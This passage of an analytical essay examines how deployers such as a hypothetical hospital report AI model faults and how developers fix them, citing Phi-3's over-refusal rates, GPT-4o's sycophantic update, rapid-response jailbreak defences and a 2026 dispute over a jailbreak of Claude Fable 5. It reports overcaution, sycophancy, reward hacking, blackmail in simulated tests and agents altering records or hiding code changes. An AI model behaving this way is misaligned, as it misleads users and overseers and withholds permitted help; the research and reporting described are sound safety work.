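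If the hospital buys through a cloud host or a software firm, the developer's promises are of little use unless the intermediary cooperates. The contract should require the intermediary to forward reports within, say, two working days, and to obtain the same terms from the developer. It also needs remedies, which could include a partial refund of fees for a missed deadline and the right to leave without penalty after repeated failures.

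A village clinic that accepts standard terms online can't negotiate any of this. A national health service or a large bank might be able to, and smaller customers could buy through a purchasing group. The federal government is perhaps best placed to negotiate, because a developer that has set up a contact and a response procedure for such a large customer could extend them to others fairly cheaply.

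### Why a deployer may stay silent

Even with a good contract, testing may not be worth the hospital's money. Suppose that a thorough exercise costs $200,000. The findings are worth $50,000 to the hospital and, once the developer has fixed the model, $5,000 to each of 99 other customers. The total benefit is

$50,000 + 99 × $5,000 = $545,000

which exceeds the cost by $345,000. But the hospital pays the whole $200,000 and gets $50,000 back, so it would lose $150,000 by testing. Each of the other customers faces similar arithmetic, and nobody tests.

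If all 100 customers paid $2,000 each, the hospital would be $48,000 better off and the others $3,000 each. But a customer who refused to pay would still get the improved model and would be $5,000 better off, a problem economists call free-riding. The developer is well placed to prevent this because it already bills every customer. It could give the hospital a $160,000 credit for the exercise and recover the money by charging the other 99 about $1,600 each.

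These sums assume that the developer acts on the findings. If it fixes the model with probability *q*, and the hospital gets its $50,000 either way by changing its own prompt and procedures, the exercise is worthwhile overall only if

$50,000 + *q* × $495,000 ≥ $200,000

so *q* must be at least about 30%. A developer that rarely responds to reports therefore removes the reason for anybody else to subsidise the testing.

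The hospital decides separately whether to report its findings. Once it has spent the $200,000 and protected its own patients, it has already gained most of the benefit it will get. Preparing the report, answering questions and retesting might cost another $10,000 in staff time. That work could be worth up to $495,000 to the other customers but very little to the hospital. Some of those customers may be competitors, and a bank has even less reason than a hospital to improve a rival's software.

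Article 26 requires a deployer with reason to suspect a risk to tell both the provider and the regulator, and to stop using the system. This makes sense when the danger is clear, but when the evidence is doubtful, it gives a hospital that depends on its AI assistant a reason to avoid looking for more evidence.

Other organisations don't report problems because nobody has decided who should. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma describes assessing about a dozen organisations' readiness for the Act. When he asked how staff would escalate a problem, when they would suspend a system or what form they would use to record the event, people often went quiet. He is a consultant on such matters, and a dozen clients is a small sample, but the remedy he implies takes little effort. The hospital can decide in advance who escalates a problem and when to suspend a system, and keep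 a blank form ready for recording the event.

### Liability and safe harbours

Lawyers may also advise silence. Suppose the hospital's test on 8 September finds 12 lost symptoms in 500 messages, and a patient dies on 20 September after the assistant omits his chest pain. In an American lawsuit, the family could demand the test results in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. They could then argue that the hospital knew about the fault and kept using the assistant. If the hospital had never tested the assistant, they would have to prove that it should have known about the fault.

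The hospital's lawyers might therefore suggest testing less, writing less down or deleting logs sooner. They might also commission the tests themselves in the hope that legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, would cover the results. But the hospital could lose that protection by sending the results to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers may fear such records too.

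Insurance may not remove the fear, because standard policies leave large gaps in cover, according to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT cited in an American Banker opinion article. The report also found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That percentage is high partly because generative AI had few users in 2021, and so few lawsuits. It also doesn't show how many of the lawsuits concerned faulty outputs.

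Keeping no records is also risky. A court may consider it negligent to use an untested system on patients, and courts can punish a party that destroys evidence when it has reason to expect a lawsuit. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It lets a court presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep good records, but gives less reason to a hospital that only used the product.

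Some disclosure policies include safe harbours, which protect testers from the developer. Critics fear that attackers would pretend to be researchers, but a developer can partly prevent this by asking testers to register. A hospital whose contract gives it a right to test is already protected from the developer, but not from a patient's family, who never agreed to the contract.

Another approach is to keep the report out of court. American law does this for the reports that hospitals must make about medical devices. Nobody can use one as evidence in a private lawsuit unless the hospital knew the information was false. A 2005 law on patient safety gives similar protection to certain information that hospitals send to approved safety organisations. But that law also makes the information confidential, so lawmakers who copied it for AI would have to let the findings reach the developer.

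Some proposals would directly reduce developers' liability. A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI products, if the developers publish how the models work and how they are known to fail. The bill would reward openness, and its supporters can argue that doctors are already responsible for choosing and supervising their tools. But it would leave more of the risk with doctors and hospitals, which can't retrain the model, and developers would have less reason to act on their reports if they no longer feared a lawsuit.

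The EU also protects individuals who report breaches of its AI Act. Article 87 extends existing whistleblower rules to them, so a hospital couldn't lawfully punish a nurse for reporting a breach to the regulator. The rules don't protect the hospital from being sued over what she reveals.

The main objection to legal protection for reports is that injured people may lose evidence they need. A careless company could also submit every embarrassing document to a reporting scheme and then claim they were all protected. A narrower rule would protect the report but leave the logs, test results and patient records available to the court. This would reassure the hospital less, because the family could still obtain the test results showing 12 failures in 500. Lawmakers could also protect the test results, but only if the hospital reported the fault promptly and took reasonable precautions in the meantime,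 such as having nurses open every message. A hospital that knew about the lost symptoms and carried on as before would have no protection.

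## How does a developer turn reports into changes?

Suppose the hospital's report gets past the support desk and reaches a team that can retrain the model. The team has to reproduce the fault, merge the report with any others about the same problem, find the general fault behind the examples, choose where to fix it, test the fix, release it and tell the hospital. Developers publish little about how they do this. Most of the public evidence comes from a few experiments and from accounts companies wrote after something went wrong.

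### From twelve examples to a general fault

The team starts by running the hospital's 500 messages on the snapshot that the report names. The output varies, so anything from about 6 to 18 lost symptoms would be consistent with the hospital's 12. Rerunning message 417 is a quicker check. It failed 7 of 20 reruns at the hospital, so if it now passes 20 in a row, the team is probably running a different system, and the cloud host's filter is the first thing to suspect.

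A fault is much harder to recognise from complaints that contain no figures. When users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, Anthropic found it difficult to distinguish the first reports from the normal variation in user feedback. The reports became more frequent and persistent towards the end of the month. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, what looked like a single decline had three independent causes. One error sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and a third made the system select lower-quality responses more often than it should have. A team that merged all the complaints into one ticket and closed it after the first repair would have left two faults in place.

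A developer can just as easily treat reports with the same cause as separate problems. An insurer might complain that summaries of its customers' letters omit cancellation dates, and the developer might file this under insurance although the cause is the same as in the hospital's report. To check for a shared cause, the team changes one feature of the hospital's messages at a time. It moves the symptom to the first line, deletes the apology, then replaces the symptom with a cancellation date. If the summary omits the date too, the fault isn't specific to medical content, and training on symptoms alone might not fix the insurer's summaries.

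The developer also has to decide what the model should have done. Ahmad and colleagues write that after a red-teaming exercise at OpenAI, staff work out whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the example breaks it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change the behaviour they want from the model. For instance, red-teamers who tested speech in GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice. This could help a fraudster, but OpenAI set a more general requirement that the model keep to a preset voice, and built evaluations that detect departures from it.

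### Where to make the change

The developer has roughly six kinds of fix available. The speeds in this table are only approximate.

| Fix | Speed | Who gets it | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hours | Users of the developer's own products | Changes unrelated answers |
| Safety classifier | Days | Everyone whose requests pass through it | Blocks harmless requests |
| Further training on examples | Weeks or months | Customers who move to the new version | More refusals; new faults elsewhere |
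| New training environment | Months | Customers who move to the new version | The model learns to please the scorer without doing the task |
| Restricted access | Hours | Chosen users, uses or functions | Legitimate customers lose a service |
| Withdrawal | About a day, if an older version is ready | Everyone on the withdrawn version | Customers lose the update's improvements too |

A system prompt is the quickest thing to change, but one line can do damage. Anthropic found this when it told Claude Code to be brief, and it removed the line after four days, according to InfoQ. A new prompt from the developer wouldn't help the hospital, which writes its own and has already tried asking for every symptom.

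Developers often use safety classifiers against jailbreaks because they can update a classifier without changing the model. Anthropic used one after Amazon found a flaw in Claude Fable 5. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a leading model is so slow and expensive that its built-in safety training is often months behind the latest attacks. But when a summary omits a patient's chest pain, a classifier can only block the summary. It can't add the missing symptom, and an empty summary would at best prompt the nurse to open the message.

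Restricting access would protect patients more reliably. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, 2024) lists several ways to do it, including blocking particular users, limiting how many requests they can send, prohibiting high-stakes uses and shutting the model down. The developer could forbid customers to use the model for patients' messages until it had a fix. The hospital would then lose its assistant overnight, with 3,000 messages due the next morning. O'Brien recommends that developers agree on fallback options with customers before an incident and notify them when a restriction begins.

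Training is the remaining option for the hospital's fault. The developer can train the model on examples of good summaries, or build a training environment, a simulated task in which the model practises and a scorer rewards its better attempts. Here the environment might be an inbox of invented messages, with a scorer that checks whether each symptom appears in the summary. The scorer would also have to penalise symptoms the patient hadn't mentioned, because otherwise the model could get full marks by listing every common symptom.

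### Microsoft's "break-fix" rounds

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft repeatedly tested and retrained Phi-3, its family of small language models. In each round, staff assembled safety data, some of it in response to feedback from the company's AI Red Team, and trained the model on it. They used benchmarks to choose the most promising versions and gave those to the red team, which worked independently of the trainers. Then they listed the remaining weaknesses and began again. The red team imitated both ordinary users who simply asked for harmful content and moderately skilled attackers who used known jailbreaks, in single prompts and in longer conversations.

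Microsoft then compared the models before and after several rounds, using prompts from the red team's tests. Harmful responses fell by 75% on average. The red team's findings had also guided the training, so some of the improvement may come from fixes to the specific weaknesses it had found. Deployers therefore can't infer from the 75% how the models would handle attacks that the red team hadn't tried.

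The models also refused many harmless requests. XSTest, a public benchmark, contains 250 harmless prompts that look suspicious and 200 that a model should refuse.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, the earlier model | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B), from Meta | 81.5% | 2.4% |

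Microsoft describes a familiar trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and judges Llama 3 slightly better than Phi-3-medium. That understates the difference, since Phi-3-medium refused five times as many safe prompts as Llama 3 and fewer unsafe ones. The trade-off is real, but some developers evidently manage it better than others.

A later exercise gives more evidence about unseen cases. Fluent speakers tested Phi-3.5-MoE, a multilingual successor, in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Repeated repair had given the model fairly broad protection, and it usually refused direct requests for harmful content and resisted common jailbreaks in all four languages. But when the red team tried a different strategy that took several turns of conversation, the model still produced violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in every language, including English.

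### Learning from one example of an attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assume that no defence will stop every jailbreak, and ask how quickly a developer can block a new one after seeing it. They used six attack strategies against three language models, each with a classifier that screened incoming requests. The defender saw as few as one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each strategy, aimed at other harmful goals, and the defender used these to improve the defence.

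The best of five methods retrained the classifier on the imitations. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered versions, which an attacker might devise after the originals stopped working, by a factor of more than 15. In a separate comparison across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was 12% when the classifier trained only on the observed examples and about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of imitations, so most of the benefit came from generating varied imitations. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

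The difference between 240 and 15 is a useful measure of how much protection is lost when an attacker alters an attack. The altered attacks were still related to ones the defender had already seen, so neither figure shows how well the defence would work against an entirely new strategy. The experiment also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful attack afterwards. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that responding afterwards is of little use if a single harmful answer could cause a catastrophe.

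Piet and colleagues extended the idea from a single repair to ten months of real attacks, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first but 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week, using its own verdicts as labels, cut the misses from 4% to 0.3% when the researchers allowed one false alarm per thousand harmless requests. This kind of repair therefore becomes less effective over time, but a developer can renew it with little effort. The method relies on attacks changing gradually, and the researchers assumed that attackers didn't adapt to the classifier. They also built a second tool to detect completely new attacks. It misses more attacks overall but caught some that the retrained classifier missed.

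Both studies trained classifiers to recognise attacks, which is easier than teaching a model to write better summaries. The hospital's developer can still use imitations. It could generate several thousand messages from twelve failures, varying the symptoms, openings and languages, and have clinicians check a sample.

### Forty cases sent, forty kept

Training a model on a reported case makes the desired answer to that case more likely, but the model can learn to give that answer in more than one way. It might learn to read to the end of a message, or it might learn that a prescription request followed by an apology usually hides chest pain. Either would give a perfect score on the reported cases, so the developer can't tell from that score which one the model has learned.

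The hospital can find out by withholding some cases. Suppose it writes more messages until it has 80 on which the old model has lost a symptom at least once. It sends 40 to the developer and keeps the rest. Half of the messages it keeps resemble the ones it sent, and the other half are kinds the report doesn't include, such as a change of address followed by a sudden severe headache. It then reruns the old model on all 80 for a fair baseline, because the model won't fail every time on a message it failed on once. The table gives hypothetical results for the old model and three possible repairs.

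| Version | Symptoms lost: 40 sent | 20 kept, similar | 20 kept, new kinds | Average summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 18 | 9 | 10 | 30 words |
| A: trained on the 40 cases | 0 | 7 | 9 | 30 words |
| B: trained on 3,000 varied messages | 1 | 1 | 3 | 34 words |
| C: rewarded only for keeping symptoms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 190 words |

If the hospital tested only the cases it sent, A would look like a complete success and B marginally worse. On the 40 cases it kept, A reduced the losses from 19 to 16, which could easily be chance, while B reduced them from 19 to four. B fixes the fault, but 40 messages are too few to show how well, since the 95% interval for its loss rate runs from about 4% to 23%. Version C loses nothing because it copies out most of the message, so a nurse would gain little over reading the original. The hospital needs the last column for the same reason that Microsoft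 needed the safe prompts in XSTest.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, found the pattern of version A in real models. They had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, including deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks, in small open models. They measured each method by the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed:

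share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

For version A, this is 100% on the cases sent and 16% on those kept. In the experiment, a team of agents worked on a single test of prompt injection, in which text planted in a document hijacks the model. Their method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same fault, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). Three other teams each worked on one jailbreak test, and their best methods had almost no average effect on tests the teams hadn't used. Some methods raised scores by making the model refuse nearly everything, and the researchers had to reject them.

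The agents in these experiments saw only scores, never the test questions, but by repeatedly keeping whatever scored best they still ended up with repairs that fitted one test. A developer that promises not to train on the hospital's messages can therefore still overfit to them if it uses them to choose among many versions.

Results were much better when the agents had to improve on three to five tests at once. The researchers combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so progress on one test couldn't make up for a lack of progress on another. The leading method for each of the ten faults then also improved the score on a test the agents had never used. These faults all had established public tests, and the researchers didn't check whether the gains would survive later training on other tasks. Still, the result suggests that a developer should combine the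 hospital's messages with the insurer's letters and other customers' cases before it trains anything.

Automating the search for repairs may also make deployers' tests more valuable. In a further trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. With about 2,400 training examples, it reached 65% on a simulated audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The agent had optimised for that same audit, which biases the comparison in its favour. But if searching for a repair takes only days, the main shortage will be of good tests for the fault, such as a deployer's 500 graded messages.

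In Anthropic's simulated workplace tests, leading models had sometimes resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to the test reduced the blackmail rate significantly but didn't improve results on a separate, held-out assessment. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, carried over better to other situations, although neither resembled the test. A later post on Anthropic's blog reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but also that a broad search of new simulated settings still found agents altering records and hiding a change to computer code.

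Ordinary software has the same weakness. *P2Patch* (2026), a study of automated repairs to security holes, attacked programs again after a repair had blocked the original exploit. In about two out of five runs, another route to the same vulnerability still worked.

If the hospital tells the developer which of its 40 withheld cases failed, they become reported cases and lose their value as a test. Even if the hospital reveals only the totals, a developer that submits ten versions and releases the one with the best total has begun to fit its system to them. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by using one held-out test to choose among leading methods and a separate audit to judge the winner. The hospital could do the same by writing 40 new messages for the final check.

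### The update that users liked

Good test results can still mislead a developer if none of the tests covers the fault. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, some of them for very personal advice.

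User feedback contributed to the problem in both training and testing. OpenAI had added to the model's training a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. As one of its tests for such faults before the full release, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it.

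Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations of behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

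By Sunday 27 April, early use, including user feedback, had shown OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which removed much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability block a release even when user tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to experts' impressions, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. This account and these promises come from OpenAI itself, so they show what it intended to do.

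In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer at that moment, but it can't record a harm that appears a week later or one that the user can't see. Suppose the hospital's nurses rated two versions of the assistant, and 90% approved of short summaries that sometimes lose a symptom while 85% approved of longer ones that don't. The nurses would have no reason to mark down an omission they hadn't noticed. If the developer trained on those ratings, it would favour the more popular but more dangerous version.

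Ratings still help a developer decide which exchanges to examine because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But for evidence about safety, someone also has to compare the output with the original message or with what later happened to the patient. The hospital's report includes these comparisons for 500 cases.

### Telling the reporter

Once the developer has released a fix, the hospital needs to know which version contains it. During the problems of 2025, Anthropic told everybody at once through its public status page. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records the investigation, a notice on 12 September that Anthropic had identified the causes and put mitigations in place, and a final entry on 17 September linking to its technical account. A customer could tell from these entries when to rerun its tests, but not whether Anthropic had found the particular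 fault the customer had reported.

Some developers also credit outsiders for specific changes, as OpenAI did with the invited red-teamers who tested GPT-4o's voice. Anthropic came closer to crediting customers when it traced users' complaints about Claude Code to changes it had made, since some of those people presumably used the tool at work. But the complaints were about the quality of programming help, and Anthropic fixed the products around the model, so the case doesn't show that a deployer's safety finding led a developer to retrain a model.

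A useful credit can be short. The developer might write in its release note, "Summaries of long messages now omit facts from later paragraphs less often (3 of 500 new test messages, previously 12). A hospital group reported the problem." The insurer, which had filed its own complaint about cancellation dates, would then know which version to test.

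## What happened when Amazon found a flaw in Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, Anthropic changed the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way past them. The public rarely learns both what one company found and what another changed as a result. But Amazon is not much like the hospital group. Also, by the time Anthropic announced the repair, a US government order had led Anthropic to take the model offline.

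### Distributor, customer, investor and competitor

Amazon distributes Claude through Bedrock and also deploys it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon was in the first group of companies to use Mythos, a restricted line of Anthropic models with strong hacking skills, to find and repair vulnerabilities in their own software. Amazon also trains its own Nova models, which compete with Claude.

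The two companies also have large financial ties. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Anthropic has committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years, according to an announcement quoted in TweakTown's *Anthropic's own $13 billion investor helped get the White House to ban*. Fortune (2026) attributes more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter to Anthropic.

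These roles gave Amazon conflicting interests. As an investor and distributor, it stood to lose money if sales of the model stopped, so it is less likely to have exaggerated the problem. As a competitor, it might gain if sales stopped, and as a cloud provider to public agencies, it had a separate reason to warn the government. Amazon's motives are therefore weak evidence of how serious the flaw was.

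The case is also limited evidence about deployers, because Amazon's researchers found the flaw by testing the safeguards of a newly released model, not by using it in an Amazon product. Their work was closer to outside red-teaming than to the hospital's tests of its own assistant.

### From release to withdrawal and back

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and press reports describe the following events. All times are US Eastern.

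| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells US officials about his researchers' findings |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
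| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls; Anthropic announces a new safety classifier |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The order barred Anthropic only from providing the models to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

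Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials to complain on the Thursday evening and Friday morning. Officials and Anthropic's side also disagree about the hours before the order. Officials say they spent much of Friday urging Anthropic to act. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* cites a person close to the company who said the first request to speak to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, came around noon.

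### When did Amazon tell Anthropic?

The public record does not show when or how Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan write that it did so "promptly" but give no date. Kahn (2026), also writing for Fortune, wrote that it was unclear when Amazon first made contact. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. In its own timeline, Anthropic mentions that the government became aware of the Amazon report, but not when Anthropic itself did.

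Anthropic probably had the report for between a few hours and three days before the government acted. If the researchers used the public version of Fable, they cannot have found the flaw before 9 June. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, that it had already reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. It had also given a copy to Katie Moussouris, the bug-bounty specialist. Her account, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, implies that she had the copy before the order. Without knowing exactly when Anthropic received the report, outsiders cannot judge whether Amazon gave Anthropic a fair chance to respond or whether the company was slow.

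It is also unclear who prompted the tests. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy mentioned the flaw on a call about something else, and that officials then encouraged him to contact the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Politico quoted a source as saying the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If officials requested the tests, Amazon was partly testing the model for the government.

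### The dispute over severity

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried to get the same results from weaker models. It reports that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, also produced the exploit demonstration.

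Anthropic says the technique only got into a "safety margin". The company sets Fable's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a small classifier error doesn't let a dangerous request through. By this account, the researchers got help that Fable would normally refuse as a precaution, but not the advanced hacking help that the margin is meant to prevent. Anthropic also says that thousands of hours of testing before release had not produced a universal jailbreak.

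Moussouris agrees that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work. She has long experience judging vulnerabilities, and at the time she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. But Anthropic chose her. Amazon's report also does not appear to be public, so other experts cannot easily check her reading or Anthropic's comparison.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. It had over 40 signatories by the Sunday evening, including people from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*), and nearly 150 a few days later (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). The signatories argued that other leading models had the same capability and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. According to Moussouris, colleagues who signed had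 not read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore good evidence of what security professionals thought other models could do, but weaker evidence about Amazon's finding.

The government has published much less. One official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos's level. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that he had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the flaw or paused access. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that a US official said the government had run its own tests. The results do not appear to be public.

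Amazon has not explained how severe it considers the flaw. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, including those from other developers. His worry is consistent with Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same things, although he evidently found that less reassuring than Anthropic did.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides asked different questions. Anthropic and the letter's signatories asked what an attacker would gain from the reported outputs, which is very little if Anthropic's tests are right. Officials seem to have been asking whether they could trust the safeguards around an unusually capable model. Haiku's ability to produce the same code matters less to that question, because Haiku has no Mythos-level abilities to protect. The safeguards' failure on an easy task might mean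 they would also fail on harder ones, or the failure might be confined to the safety margin, as Anthropic says. To settle this, someone would have to try the same technique on harder tasks and publish the results.

The flaw may not have been the only reason for the order, so the order's severity is a poor measure of how serious the flaw was. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this suspicion with the company. Anthropic had also been fighting the Pentagon for months over military uses of its models.

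### A classifier that blocks over 99%

Anthropic addressed the flaw with a new classifier and did not announce any change to the model's weights. According to the company, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

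Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, an attacker whom Fable refuses may get similar help there. This fits Anthropic's view that the original outputs were harmless, but it also means that the 99% figure measures how often Fable refuses, which may be quite different from how often an attacker fails to get help.

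The 99% figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic has not published how many attempts it made, how much it varied them or whether it held any back from training. As in the *Rapid Response* experiments, protection may be much weaker against altered versions of the technique. The figure also doesn't show how Fable would handle a different kind of technique.

Anthropic concedes that the classifier used for the repair also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. Even a low rate could affect many people. Suppose programmers send Fable a million requests a day and 200 of them use the reported technique. A classifier that catches 99% of those 200 would block 198. If it also flagged 0.5% of harmless requests, it would interrupt about 5,000 of them a day, or 25 for every request that used the technique.

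Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the flaw would make the model worse for defenders. In July she followed up with a post, *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, listed on her company's site. Anthropic adjusted its safety measures again when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

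Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's post includes none of the centre's results. Their judgement covers both sets of safeguards, so it doesn't show that the new classifier improved anything. The government's decision to lift the controls is more independent evidence that it was satisfied. But Anthropic announced several other commitments that day, including earlier government access to future models and computing power for government research, and these may have influenced the decision as much as the classifier did.

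### Ninety minutes, then eighteen days

Anthropic could not have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes. It could meet the deadline only by withdrawing the model, so the government had more or less chosen the remedy when it set that deadline. The replacement safeguard was ready within 18 days, though Anthropic has not published how much of that time was spent on engineering rather than negotiation. The company had its newest models off the market and senior staff in Washington, so the fix got a priority that the hospital can't expect for a report of lost symptoms.

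Anthropic later acknowledged that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for when to intervene. It has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon and others. The scale would help, but it can't settle a dispute if both sides keep their test results private. The draft also gives great weight to what weaker models can already do, so it would tend to support Anthropic's side in the dispute over this flaw.

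Amazon was entitled to warn the government, as any deployer that finds a real danger should be, but officials had no established procedure for weighing such a warning. A presidential order of 2 June had called for security reviews of new models, but Anthropic released Fable before the review process was in place, according to The Decoder. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release. The company has since promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and it has opened a separate programme for reports about Fable.

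The outcome could make other companies more reluctant to report flaws. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might discourage developers from being open with the government. Deployers have a similar reason for caution, since they can lose access to a model after warning about it. One Amazon engineer told Fortune that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched", while others were sorry they never got to try Fable.

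Customers who hadn't reported anything also lost the model. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals in the UK had been using Fable 5 before Anthropic switched it off. A hospital that relied on it for patients' messages would have had one evening to find a replacement, unless a second model had already passed the hospital's tests.

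## Does feedback from deployers make models safer?

A developer can change its model in response to a report without making the model safer. Evidence on whether deployers' feedback improves safety comes at four levels, and the hospital could succeed at one level but fail at the next.

| Level | What the hospital would have to show | A case that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | Its tests produce summaries that lose a symptom, and the failures recur | Singapore's pilot |
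| Flaws fixed | The developer changes something, and the reported messages now pass | Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 |
| Fixes that hold on new cases | Messages the developer never saw pass too | The *Rapid Response* experiments |
| Less harm in use | Fewer patients wait too long for urgent care | None of the cases so far |

The findings in the table's three cases came from specialist testing firms, Amazon's safeguard testers and the *Rapid Response* researchers, rather than from ordinary deployer feedback. Microsoft's repairs to Phi-3 fall between "flaws fixed" and "fixes that hold on new cases", because the same red team influenced both the training and the test.

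A reduction in harm is the hardest to show because it depends on what people do as well as on the model. If the nurses had already been opening every message as a precaution, a perfect fix would save them time, but no patient would be seen sooner.

### Epic's sepsis model

The best-documented case of hospitals finding fault with a model they bought, and later getting a better one, involves a model that predicts sepsis, not a language model. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the medical-records company Epic released a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted facts about each patient to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

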